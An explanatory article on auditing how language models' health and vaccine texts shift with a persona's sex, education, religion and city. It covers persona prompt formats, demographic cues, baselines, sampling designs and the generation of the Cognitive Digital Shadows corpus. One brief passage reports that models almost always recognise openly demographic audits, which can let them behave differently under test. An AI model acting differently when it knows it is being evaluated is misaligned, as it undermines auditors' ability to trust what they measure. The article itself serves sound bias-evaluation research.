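# Auditing how language models' health texts change with the sex, education, religion and city of a persona

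## What these audits compare, and when a difference counts as bias

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models, and health is one of the subjects people ask them about most. A model's output depends on the prompt, the text it is given, which often describes a person. To audit a model for demographic effects, researchers change that description, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and compare the resulting texts.

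Suppose a researcher sends a model this prompt: "You are a man with a master's degree who lives in Rome. Your religion is Hinduism. Is it a good idea to get a COVID-19 vaccine?" The researcher then sends it again with "Islam" in place of "Hinduism". A description like this is a persona prompt, and two prompts that differ in only one attribute form a counterfactual pair. If the two prompts consistently produce different texts, the stated religion must be the reason, because nothing else changed. The profile of the man in Rome is a worked example in *Mapping how LLMs debate societal issues when shadowing human personality traits* (Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella, 2026), taken from its corpus of 190,000 model-written texts.

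The texts can differ in framing, which is the set of aspects, causes and remedies they put forward. For example, one might focus on protecting elderly parents and the other on side effects. They can also differ in affective tone, the emotions they express, or in topic grounding, which is how far a text stays centred on vaccination.

"Consistently" matters here because the same prompt sent twice will usually produce two different texts. The model gives every possible next word a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random according to them. Before converting the scores, the program divides them by a setting called the sampling temperature. Near zero, it almost always draws the top-scoring word, while at higher settings it draws unlikely words more often. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella used 0.7. At that setting, an auditor can learn almost nothing from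 one text for the Hindu persona and one for the Muslim persona, so they need many texts from each prompt.

### Writing as, to or about a person

The prompt above makes the man a speaker persona, so the model has to write as him. If the prompt began with "I am" instead of "You are", he would be an audience persona, a user who wants an answer. If it began with "My patient is", he would be the subject of the text, and someone else would be reading it. The model's task is different in each of the three prompts, even though the question about the vaccine is the same.

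When a model writes as the man, it is imitating him. If many men like him have doubts about the vaccine, a text full of doubts may be a good imitation, whether or not it is medically accurate. When he asks the question himself, he presumably wants to know whether the vaccine is safe and useful for him, and the opinions of other Hindus in Rome are of little help. When a doctor asks about him, the text influences the doctor's decision, and the man may never see the text.

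Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) drew this three-way distinction for gender in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, and they have some evidence that it matters. They trained a classifier to guess the gender of a text's author. It averaged 78% accuracy across male and female authors, but only 47% when the task was to guess the gender of the person the text was about. The cues to an author's gender evidently differ from the cues to the gender of the person described. This result covers only gender in one set of English sentences, but there is no obvious reason to expect religion or education to be simpler.

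Researchers use "persona" both for someone the model imitates and for a user it answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) defines sociodemographic persona prompting as steering a model to align with a given group or person, which covers only the first meaning. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues use the second in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026). Two papers can therefore both report persona effects when one has measured imitation and the other advice.

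### Sensitivity is a measurement, bias is a verdict

Demographic sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when one attribute changes and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Auditors can measure it without deciding what the model should have written, but they have to decide that before calling the change bias.

Much of the literature skips that step. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and defined demographic bias as "systematic variation in model outputs" by characteristics such as gender, race or age. Under that definition, a model that mentions pregnancy to a woman of 30 but not to a man of 30 is biased. The review's main finding is that 22 of the 24 studies found bias, which is hard to reconcile with its summary table, where four studies are listed as having minimal bias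 or none. Even a corrected count would not separate useful variation from harmful variation.

The tests themselves have the same problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) examines 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that 32 assume groups should get the same treatment. A model that ignored group membership would do well on those 32.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, distinguish more carefully between sensitivity and bias. They took real chatbot conversations by people whose demographics they knew, added a yes-or-no question about whether the user should seek medical attention for a symptom, and compared the model's probability of answering "yes" across groups. Their sensitivity score is the share of questions on which two groups get significantly different answers. Their bias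 score measures whether the answers lean in one direction across all the questions.

Sensitivity can be high even when there is no overall lean. Suppose a model sends women to the doctor more often than men for five of ten symptoms and less often for the other five. Sensitivity is 100%, but the overall lean could be zero. Women with one of the last five symptoms would still be sent to the doctor less often than men, so a bias score near zero does not show that a model is unbiased.

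The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions, and overall it was more likely to advise Black users to see a doctor. That share is not an estimate for health questions in general, because Kearney and colleagues picked the questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

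### Three standards for judging a difference

Kearney and colleagues can call their differences wrong because a doctor checked in advance that, for every symptom, the need for medical attention did not depend on the user's demographics. They can therefore apply the strictest standard for an audit, which is that the output should not change with the persona. This standard suits medical facts given to a user. For example, whether COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility does not depend on the user's religion, so a Hindu and a Muslim should get the same correct answer.

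Weeber and colleagues give the example of a medical question that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered "yes" when the prompt contained no information about the user. When the user gave a name, the answer stayed "yes" for a man's name but became "no" for a woman's or gender-neutral name, a clear violation of equal treatment. When the user stated a gender outright, the answer was "no" for all three genders. A comparison between genders would find no difference in that case, even though stating any of the three changed the answer. A test that only compares groups also can't detect an error that every group receives, such as a vaccine myth the model repeats to everyone.

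When a model simulates the opinions of different groups, its output should differ by as much as the real groups do. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of one group and 80% of another would accept a vaccine. If a model writes a thousand texts in the voice of each group, about 60% of the first set and 80% of the second should express acceptance. Results of 75% for both would erase a real difference, while 20% and 95% would exaggerate it. This test requires survey data for each group, and probably nobody has polled Hindu men with master's degrees in Rome. Without such a poll, a gap between two speaker personas shows that the model responds to the persona, but not whether that response is biased. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella warn that their own corpus is no substitute for human opinion.

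A looser standard between these allows the output to change if there is a good reason. The reason may be clinical. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a rare side effect of the mRNA vaccines and is more common in young men, so an answer to a young man might justifiably say more about it. City can matter too, because vaccination programmes differ between countries. Readability is another possible reason, since shorter sentences and fewer technical terms may better serve a reader with little schooling.

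But almost any difference can be given a reason. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which examines how models predict the side effects of drugs, includes a case where a model reasoned that Arabic-speaking patients are more likely to get abdominal pain. This looks like a clinical argument, but the language a patient speaks at home is not a clinical factor. Omar and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the race mentioned in the prompt. A patient's race doesn't indicate how well they read, and their years of schooling indicate it only weakly.

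Experts also disagree about which reasons for a difference are good. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) gave raters pairs of medical questions that differed only in a person's identity or other context, along with answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model. The raters judged whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ and whether the actual answers showed bias. Health equity specialists were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ.

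When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias in pairs where the model's answers diverged. There was no clear relationship between the similarity of the answers and reported bias when raters thought the ideal answers should differ. The study therefore doesn't provide a usable rule for scoring differences that might be justified.

What counts as clinically relevant also changes over time. Some older formulas for estimating kidney function adjust for the patient's race, which the newer recommended formulas no longer do. Most raters in the same study did not flag answers that recommended the old formulas.

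### Where the standards collide

In most cases, the role of the person in the prompt determines whether a difference counts as bias. A model imitating that person should write as the real group does. When the person is the user, the facts should stay the same, but the rest of the text can vary if there is a reason for it. Cases are hard to judge when two standards apply to the same text.

One case is a speaker persona whose words reach real readers. A model playing a vaccine-hesitant man may repeat the myth that vaccines cause infertility. That could be accurate as imitation, but the same text is misinformation if it is posted on social media without a label.

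Making a text easier to read can conflict with keeping it complete, because simpler text is often shorter. If the version for a reader without a degree leaves out the side effects, the model has changed the medical content as well as the style. An auditor can check the medical content separately from the reading level, which a single similarity score between two texts does not do.

Differences tied to religion are even harder to judge. Some vaccines contain gelatine from pigs, and a Muslim user might be glad to read, without having asked, that the common COVID-19 vaccines do not. Another might resent the assumption that they were worried about it. Weeber and colleagues distinguish desirable personalization from undesirable bias, and this addition could be either, depending on the reader.

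Wang and colleagues suggest separating tests of fact from tests that embed a value, and both from tests that record an association without specifying the right output. More than half of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed were of the last kind, as is an audit that reports only that Hindu and Muslim vaccine texts differ. Their own benchmarks contain equal numbers of questions where groups warrant different answers and questions where they don't. On the first kind, they score how often the model picks the correct group, with one third as the chance level. They use the second kind to catch a model that differentiates between groups when it shouldn't. A vaccine audit could copy this design by pairing questions about pregnancy, where sex matters, with questions about whether the vaccine alters DNA, where it doesn't.

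Models tend to do badly when differences in treatment are warranted. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) attributes this to models defaulting to treating everyone the same when a judgement is complicated. Prompting them to identify the relevant group differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If that account is right, identical texts for different personas are weak evidence of good judgement, because this default would produce them too.

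### Why health, and why vaccines

These texts have a large audience. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, based on a June 2026 survey. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an analysis of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans, health was the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations.

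Among health topics, vaccination suits these audits unusually well. Medical experts agree that COVID-19 vaccines reduce the risk of severe illness, so an auditor can tell when a text gets the basic facts wrong. Real attitudes vary with religion, education and place, so the auditor can compare simulated opinions with real ones. People also write about vaccines with fear, trust and anger, so the auditor can measure differences in emotional tone. Treating a sprained ankle also involves accepted medical facts, but texts about it would show little variation in attitude and little emotion.

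Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella give a somewhat different rationale, which is that their topics combine empirical uncertainty, moral reasoning and relevance to identity. There is a medical consensus on COVID vaccines, but their prompt leaves room for uncertainty because it asks how to manage discussions about healthcare and the vaccines, not whether the vaccines work. No survey or textbook contains the correct answer to that question. A Hindu persona and a Muslim persona can give quite different replies without either being medically wrong, so an auditor who wants to apply the strict standard has to find and check the medical claims in the replies.

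Vaccines also have a drawback as a test case. Developers know the subject is sensitive, and their safety training may lead models to write the same careful, favourable text for every persona. A small difference between groups on vaccines might therefore not mean that the difference is small on back pain or contraception, where developers have had less reason to intervene.

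## How the person is written into the prompt

Two auditors who both choose vaccination as the topic and a Hindu man with a master's degree as the persona can still write quite different prompts and get different results. They have to choose how to assign the role, how to reveal each attribute, how many attributes to include and in what order, and where in the prompt to put the description.

### Three ways to write the same man

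Here is the man in Rome from the previous section, in the three role formats that researchers use most:

- Direct: "You are a man with a master's degree who lives in Rome. Your religion is Hinduism. Is it a good idea to get a COVID-19 vaccine?"
- Third person: "Think of a man with a master's degree who lives in Rome. His religion is Hinduism. Would he say it is a good idea to get a COVID-19 vaccine?"
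- Interview: the prompt is a transcript in which an interviewer asks about gender, education, home and religion, and the interviewee gives the man's answers, such as "My religion is Hinduism". The last question is about the vaccine, and the model has to supply the reply.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues, reviewed 47 earlier papers and found the direct format in 30, the third person in 14 and the interview in only 4. The researchers then tested all three formats, combining each with three ways of giving the demographics: a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a label with its category ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Five open models wrote as people from 15 groups, which combined five races or ethnicities with three genders. For each persona prompt, the researchers collected 100 self-descriptions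 and 100 social media bios.

Their main measure of stereotyping was the number of marked words, words that appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of a reference group (White for race, male for gender). For Black women the marked words included "strength" and "resilience", and for Middle Eastern men "faith" and "hospitality". Compared with the direct format, the interview format lowered the count by 3.5 words (the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2) to 15 words (Gemma 3 27B). Using names instead of plain labels lowered it by 4.5 to 19 words. Rewording a prompt without changing its format moved the count by less than two words, and the effect was significant for only one of the five models. Third-person prompts produced about as much stereotyping as the direct format.

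The way a prompt assigns a persona can also change the language of the response, which can mislead automatic text analysis. In the same study, when the prompt directly assigned the role of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 wrote 72% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompt was entirely in English. With the interview format, the share was zero. An English emotion dictionary would find almost no emotion in a Spanish text, so an auditor using one could mistake a change of language for a change of tone.

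Models drop the role more often when the prompt is written as an interview. Gemma answered as an AI assistant, or refused, in up to 100% of cases for some combinations of format and group. Lutz and colleagues removed these texts before counting words, so some of Gemma's results are based on far fewer texts than others.

In the closed task, the researchers gave each model 100 opinion survey questions and compared its probabilities over the answer options with the answers of real Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The interview format brought four of the five models closer to the human answers, but the gain was modest. For the best model, the distance fell from about 0.14 to 0.12, while random answers would score 0.25.

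The best model was the smallest of the five, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse than random answering. The smaller model also came closer to the human distribution in both families that had two sizes, so OLMo's lead isn't only because it is a better family for this purpose. The large Llama correctly predicted the majority opinion in a group, but in 88% of cases it gave one option a probability above 0.999. If 60% of a group would accept a vaccine, a model like that writes acceptance nearly every time, which matches the majority view but greatly overstates how many people hold it.

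A model may also adopt the identity that the prompt gives to its user. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models who their user was, and some replies, mostly from the smaller models, began with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition". An audit of health advice would then be measuring imitation instead, so an auditor should check the texts to see who is speaking.

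### Labels, names and other cues

All three prompts about the man in Rome state his religion outright. They could instead give him a name common among Hindus and let the model infer his religion. Studies of job discrimination have long used names to signal race, because employers see an applicant's name on an application but not their race.

In *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between stating a persona's race or gender and giving only a name. In one task, GPT-4o judged whether social media posts were offensive while playing 641 personas. Earlier research had found that women and Black people call more such posts offensive than men and White people do. When the prompt stated race, GPT-4o reproduced the racial gap but made it very large, at 2.15 standard deviations. When the prompt gave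 only a name, there was no significant racial gap. The gender gap was 0.87 standard deviations when the prompt stated gender and 0.28 when it gave only a name.

The researchers also had the personas answer open questions, for example about policing and immigration. For every word and short phrase, they calculated how strongly its frequency was associated with the persona's race or gender, separately for personas with labels and personas with names. The two sets of associations had an average correlation of only 0.12, so audits using names and audits using labels would have reported almost unrelated vocabularies for the same groups.

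Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that included health questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer had broken the law. Four kinds of cue signalled the user's race: a label, a first name, earlier conversations by real people of that group, or African American dialect. For each question, the researchers measured how much the answer with a cue differed from the answer without one.

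These shifts were nearly the same for Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, with a correlation of about 0.98. Within one group, the correlation between shifts under two different kinds of cue was about 0.66, so the kind of cue mattered more than the race it indicated. Part of the 0.98 probably comes from the added text, since any extra line before a question can change the answer, regardless of its content.

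The direction of the bias also varied with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues in seven models and found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because they correlate the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. Chest pain will get more "yes, see a doctor" answers than a mild headache under any cue, and that alone produces a high correlation. When Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups, the results depended heavily on the cue. Of 24 comparisons, 20 showed a significant difference when users stated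 their own age, gender or race, 9 when the cue was a real person's earlier conversation, and 1 when the cue was a name in the system message.

Names may have little effect because models often don't infer race from them. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when given a label, but only 9% to 36% of the time when given a name, depending on the list of names. This makes the benefit of names in Lutz and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. A text about "Ms. Smalls" may contain fewer stereotypes about Black women because the model didn't identify her as Black. Lutz and colleagues saw something similar when a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", who was supposed to be a Black American, was described as a history enthusiast from Paris.

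Labels can draw too much attention to the attribute being tested. Few people begin a health question by stating their religion, and a model may take the statement as a request for an answer tailored to that religion. It may also recognise that it is being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models almost always recognised openly demographic audits.

Realistic cues matter less for a speaker persona, because the prompt only has to tell the model whom to imitate, and a label does that most reliably. They matter a lot for an audience persona, so the auditor should use at least one cue that real users give off and report each cue's result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Names can't cover all four attributes, because a name can indicate sex and hint at religion but doesn't reveal a person's level of education.

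### How many attributes, in what order, and where

Adding attributes makes a persona look more like a person, but one attribute can change the effect of another. Giorgi and colleagues compared the vocabulary GPT-4o used when given personas with five attributes and personas with only one. The words associated with political ideology stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.70, but for gender the correlation was only 0.18. An auditor who measured gender only inside the full persona would measure something quite different from the effect of gender alone.

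Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar competition between attributes in newer models. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those people. When they withheld the attribute that influenced an answer most, the second most influential attribute took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. So if the persona already says that tradition is important to the man in Rome, adding his religion may change little even if the model is sensitive to religion.

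Researchers disagree on whether more detailed personas improve simulations. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite work in which more attributes brought simulated answers closer to real ones, and other work in which irrelevant details such as a favourite colour lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared the internal numerical states that different personas produced in the models. In one model, the average distance between these states fell by about 60% when the personas went from age and gender alone to much richer descriptions. A long description may therefore hide the effect of the one attribute that the auditor changes. It is safest to test each attribute twice, once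 alone and once within the full persona.

The order of the attributes seems to matter less than the wording. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged 310 moral dilemmas as people from five countries. Changing the order of ten descriptors moved the error score by 0.008, while changing the wording of the instruction moved it by 0.037. The test covered only one 7-billion-parameter model and three orders, so an auditor should still vary both. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which simulates voters, uses ten versions of each persona prompt that differ in wording and sentence order. With several versions, an auditor can see whether an effect of religion persists when the phrasing changes.

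The description can go in the user's message or in the system message, which contains standing instructions that a chatbot's operator writes and the user usually doesn't see. Two studies disagree about which has more influence. Neumann and colleagues had models describe 50 demographic groups to different audiences. In five of six models, the negativity of the descriptions varied more between audiences when the audience was named in the system message than when it was named in the user's message. Weeber and colleagues found more differences between groups when the information was in the user's message, and suggest that it has more weight there because it comes later.

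The wording may explain much of this conflict. In Neumann and colleagues' user condition, the message just had "I am" followed by the identity. Their system message also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". This instruction to adapt would probably increase the differences in either position. To isolate the effect of position, an auditor has to use the same sentence in both places.

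### What each label brings with it

Some prompts require the model to infer more about the person than the listed attributes. The template in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, then adds that the model has "the cultural and personal background of someone with these demographics". Even without that sentence, a model will associate other characteristics with each label, so an auditor who changes the label changes those too.

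"Male" and "female" can refer to the body, which matters for pregnancy and the risk of myocarditis, while "man" and "woman" also refer to a social identity. Neumann and colleagues list female, male and intersex under sex, and woman, man, transgender, cisgender and non-binary under gender. If a prompt says only "You are a woman", the model has to fill in other details, such as whether she is pregnant. This is enough for a study of opinions, but a prompt about side effects in pregnancy should state that the persona is pregnant. An audit limited to men and women may also miss the largest differences. Weeber and colleagues found that answers to non-binary users differed from answers to men or women in six of eight tasks.

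Education is correlated with occupation and income. If the auditor removes the master's degree from the description of the man in Rome, the model may also write as if he had a manual job, less money and less time to see a doctor. Stating the same occupation and income in both prompts limits the comparison to the effect of schooling among people with the same job and income. Without those details, the comparison also includes the effects of everything that schooling tends to lead to. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the auditor should say which one the result refers to.

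The cut-off for education also matters. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), a study of fictional applicants, records only whether someone has a degree, so it groups a person who left school at 12 with a qualified electrician. A model may also leave social position out of what it writes. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models personas with 26 attributes and asked them to introduce themselves. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender and 86% the country, but only 23% mentioned social class. Education isn't the same as class, but models may leave it out of free text in a similar way.

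The usual label for religion gives only an affiliation. "Your religion is Hinduism" fits both a man who prays every morning and a man who last entered a temple for his cousin's wedding. Their views on vaccines could differ more than those of two equally observant people from different religions. If the model treats every persona with a stated religion as devout, the audit measures the effect of devoutness but reports it as the effect of affiliation. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) treats religious affiliation and ritual participation as separate attributes, and a vaccine audit could do the same by adding "You attend services every week" or "You never attend services".

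Religion also suggests ethnicity and migration. A Hindu in Rome, unlike a Catholic there, probably has family roots in South Asia. Ethnicity can also suggest religion. In Lutz and colleagues' experiment, the word "muslim" was typical of the output for Middle Eastern men, although no prompt mentioned religion. An auditor who finds a gap between the Hindu and Catholic personas in Rome can repeat the comparison in Mumbai, where Hindus are the majority. If the gap reverses, minority status is a more likely explanation than doctrine.

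A city implies more about a persona than any other attribute. Rome implies Italy, and with it a language, a level of wealth, a public health service, a vaccination campaign and a political argument about that campaign. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by C. Wang in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52.

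Suppose texts for Rome are more favourable to vaccination than texts for Mumbai. The gap combines the difference between Italy and India with whatever sets each city apart from the rest of its country. With only one city per country, the auditor can't separate these effects. More texts for the same two cities wouldn't help, because the city and country always change together.

Testing at least two cities in each country helps separate the effect of the country from the effect of the city. If the texts for Rome and Milan are similar, and so are those for Mumbai and Delhi, the gap between Rome and Mumbai is mostly a country effect. If the texts for Rome and Milan differ as much as those for Rome and Mumbai, the model is responding to something about the cities, such as their wealth or politics. Three or four cities per country would show whether Milan is typical. A prompt that says only "You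 live in Italy" is another easy check.

### What to compare the persona with

To say that a persona changed a text, an auditor needs a text to compare it with. If that text answers the same question with no persona, the comparison changes two things at once, because the persona adds both an attribute and an instruction to be somebody. In Weeber and colleagues' experiments, adding any persona cue lowered the models' accuracy in judging personal disputes from Reddit, by up to seven percentage points.

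The measured effect of a persona's religion depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical audit, 80% of texts recommend the vaccine with no persona, 70% with "You are a person", 68% with a Hindu persona and 72% with a Muslim one. Making the persona Hindu seems to lower the rate by 12 points compared with no persona, but lowers it by only 2 compared with "You are a person". The other 10 points come from giving the model a role.

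The neutral person is therefore the better reference for the effect of an attribute, though it isn't fully neutral, because the model can assume attributes that the prompt leaves out. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the race of users who had given no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" for nearly everyone, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered that the race was unknown. If a model assumes the user is White, its output will change little when "White" is added to the prompt and more when "Black" is added.

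A persona with an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, is another useful control. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models pairs of applicants who differed in only one detail, and the models rated the two as equal whether that detail was race or a hobby. If a hobby changes vaccine texts as much as religion does, there is little reason to think the effect is specific to religion.

Many studies use one group as the reference, as Lutz and colleagues did with White and male. This makes counting words convenient, but it treats that group's texts as normal and everyone else's as deviations, which makes stereotypes about White men harder to see. Religion has no natural reference group, since Catholicism is ordinary in Rome and unusual in Mumbai. Comparing each group with the average of all groups avoids the choice, provided the groups are weighted equally.

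### Crossing attributes or drawing them at random

The last decision is which combinations of attributes to test. A fully crossed design tests every possible combination. Two sexes, three levels of education, five religions and six cities make 180 personas, and 50 texts for each make 9,000 texts. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* uses this design with five two-valued attributes, which gives 32 profiles. Each of 18 models rated every profile ten times.

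The effect of one attribute, for example having a degree, is then an average of differences:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{x}\left[\mu_m(1,x)-\mu_m(0,x)\right]$$

Here *x* is one of the 16 combinations of the other four attributes, and μ is the mean rating that model *m* gave to a profile with the degree (1) or without it (0). The formula takes the difference within each of the 16 pairs, then averages over the pairs and over the *M* = 18 models. Every pair is a counterfactual pair, so a difference in sex or age can't be mistaken for an effect of the degree. The design also shows when attributes act together, so it could detect the result reported in the study's title, which a study that varied the degree only for women couldn't have found.

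Full crossing quickly requires a lot of personas. Adding five age groups, three incomes and five political positions would increase the 180 personas to 13,500. An auditor can instead draw each attribute at random for, say, 2,000 personas. About 400 of them would have each religion, which is plenty to estimate its average effect. But only about 67 would have a given religion in a given city, and about 11 would share all four original attributes with the man in Rome. Random sampling is therefore useful for surveying many attributes, but full crossing is better for examining a few closely.

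Random draws also produce people who can't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 combinations and rejected 856 as incomplete or inconsistent. Removing such people is reasonable, but it can reintroduce the correlations between attributes that random draws are meant to avoid. If the screeners reject young people with doctorates, the remaining doctorate holders are older on average than the other personas, and the estimated effect of education includes part of the effect of age. A cleaner approach is to exclude a whole range of an attribute, such as all ages under 30, or to include age in the analysis.

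Copying personas from real people, as Suchecki and Florès did, avoids impossible combinations of attributes and represents rare kinds of people in proportion to their numbers. But the attributes are then correlated as they are in real life, so the auditor can no longer separate the effect of education from that of income by design.

Models may handle people who exist but are rare differently, like the Hindu with a master's degree in Rome. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) examines personas who hold an opinion that is unusual for their group. The texts models wrote for these personas exaggerated the group's traits less but were also less varied, and the models still tended to assume that the persona held the group's common opinions. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist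 who opposes phasing out coal because she cares about a stable power supply. This opinion is the correct answer for her, even though the rest of her description makes it improbable.

Both studies deal with unusual opinions, so their findings may not extend to unusual combinations of religion and city, though they easily could. In a fully crossed design, rare combinations count as much as common ones. If a model relies on only "Hindu" or only "Rome" when the two seldom occur together, the average religion effect mixes its behaviour on rare combinations with its behaviour on common ones. The auditor can check for this by calculating the effect separately for each group. Leaving out the rare combinations would be a mistake, because Hindus in Rome also ask health questions.

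## How a corpus of vaccine texts is generated: the Cognitive Digital Shadows case

The description of the man in Rome is a search filter that Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella applied to their corpus, Cognitive Digital Shadows (CDS), released in April 2026. It selects texts by male Hindu personas with a master's degree who live in Rome, and these personas differ in age, job, hobbies and much else. The researchers drew the corpus's personas at random, so CDS is a large practical example of the random sampling that the previous section compared with full crossing. How they drew the personas and worded the prompt determines which questions about sex, education, religion and city an auditor can answer with the texts.

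The name comes from engineering, where a digital shadow is a one-way record of what a system does, while a digital twin also sends data back to the system. Each CDS record is a shadow in that it stores one generated text with the prompt and settings that produced it.

### From a random draw to a stored text

A short program produces the records one at a time. It first picks at random whether the model writes as a human persona or as an AI assistant. It then picks one of four topics: healthcare and COVID-19 vaccines, fake content on social media, the gender gap in science, or stereotypes in science and mathematics.

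In human mode, the program also draws a persona with 17 attributes: age, biological sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, occupation, employment status, education, parents' education, city, migration status, marital status, number of children, religion, social media use, hobbies, psychological features and personality. Personality consists of five scores, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

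The program's prompt contains the persona's fields and values, the topic, and an instruction to write in the persona's tone. Every CDS persona is therefore a speaker persona, and its religion is one field among many. CDS has no texts in which religion or sex appears alone, so it can't show the effect of either by itself, which may be quite different from its effect in combination with other fields, as Giorgi and colleagues found for gender.

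The vaccine topic is "How to manage and deal with discussions about healthcare and COVID vaccines". A persona who trusts the vaccines and one who distrusts them could both reply that people should listen patiently to each other, so an auditor who wants to know whether a persona would accept the vaccine has to infer it from many of these texts.

The model must return its answer as JSON, a format with labelled parts that a program can read. The template in the prompt has four parts: an opinion of 250 to 500 words, a summary of the reasoning, a label for the tone, and citations. The opinion must be continuous prose without bullet points. Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella fixed the length and format to reduce variation between outputs, which makes the texts easier to compare but also removes differences that an auditor might want to see. For example, the opinion must be at least 250 words long whether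 the persona has little schooling or a doctorate.

The researchers chose a sampling temperature of 0.7 after a pilot with one model, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They had it write 100 texts as an AI assistant at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They measured length, valid JSON and variety of vocabulary, and found 0.7 a good compromise. A repeat with one random persona gave similar results. The pilot is decent evidence that this model produces usable texts at 0.7, but it can't show how temperature affects the differences between personas, because it included only one.

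Some auditors avoid almost all random variation by setting the temperature to 0. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how identity attributes combine, did this with 14 models, but they only had to return a number. For essays, a temperature of 0 would hide the range of texts that a model can write for the same persona.

In the last step, the program validates each record by checking that it contains the mode, the topic, an opinion and a reasoning summary. Records in human mode also need all 17 attributes. Each of the 19 models produced at least 10,000 valid records. The researchers discarded no records from DeepSeek V3.2 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, while the highest share discarded was 15.3%, for LFM2, a model from Liquid AI with only 1.2 billion parameters.

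A discard rate of 15% could distort a comparison if some personas lose more texts than others. If LFM2 sometimes responded to a request to write about vaccines as a Muslim with a plain-text refusal instead of JSON, the program would probably reject those outputs. The corpus would then keep only the texts in which the model complied. An auditor can check for this by counting the records for each religion. If the program is equally likely to pick each religion, the counts should be about equal, and a religion with clearly fewer records has probably lost some in validation.

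### Who the personas are

For most attributes, the program gives every option the same chance, so even in Rome there are about as many Hindu personas as Christian ones. The researchers list two exceptions: occupation depends on education, and migration status depends on city, with about a 20.8% chance that a persona is an immigrant. They didn't try to match any real population because they wanted to cover many different prompts.

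NVIDIA's *person sampling*, a documentation page for the company's data tools, describes the opposite approach. Its Nemotron-Personas datasets contain invented people whose age, sex, marital status, education and occupation follow census data. Matching the census is better for imitating a country's population but much worse for studying small groups. A census-based sample of Rome would contain so few Hindus with master's degrees that an auditor would need a very large number of texts to learn anything about them.

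The program sets marital status and number of children without regard to age, so it can produce a very young widow with a large family. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which proposes principles for auditing how models treat their users, cautions that implausible signals of identity may reveal a bias but misrepresent its size in real use. This matters less when auditing how a model imitates a persona than when auditing the health advice it gives, though a model may still fall back on a stereotype when a persona makes little sense.

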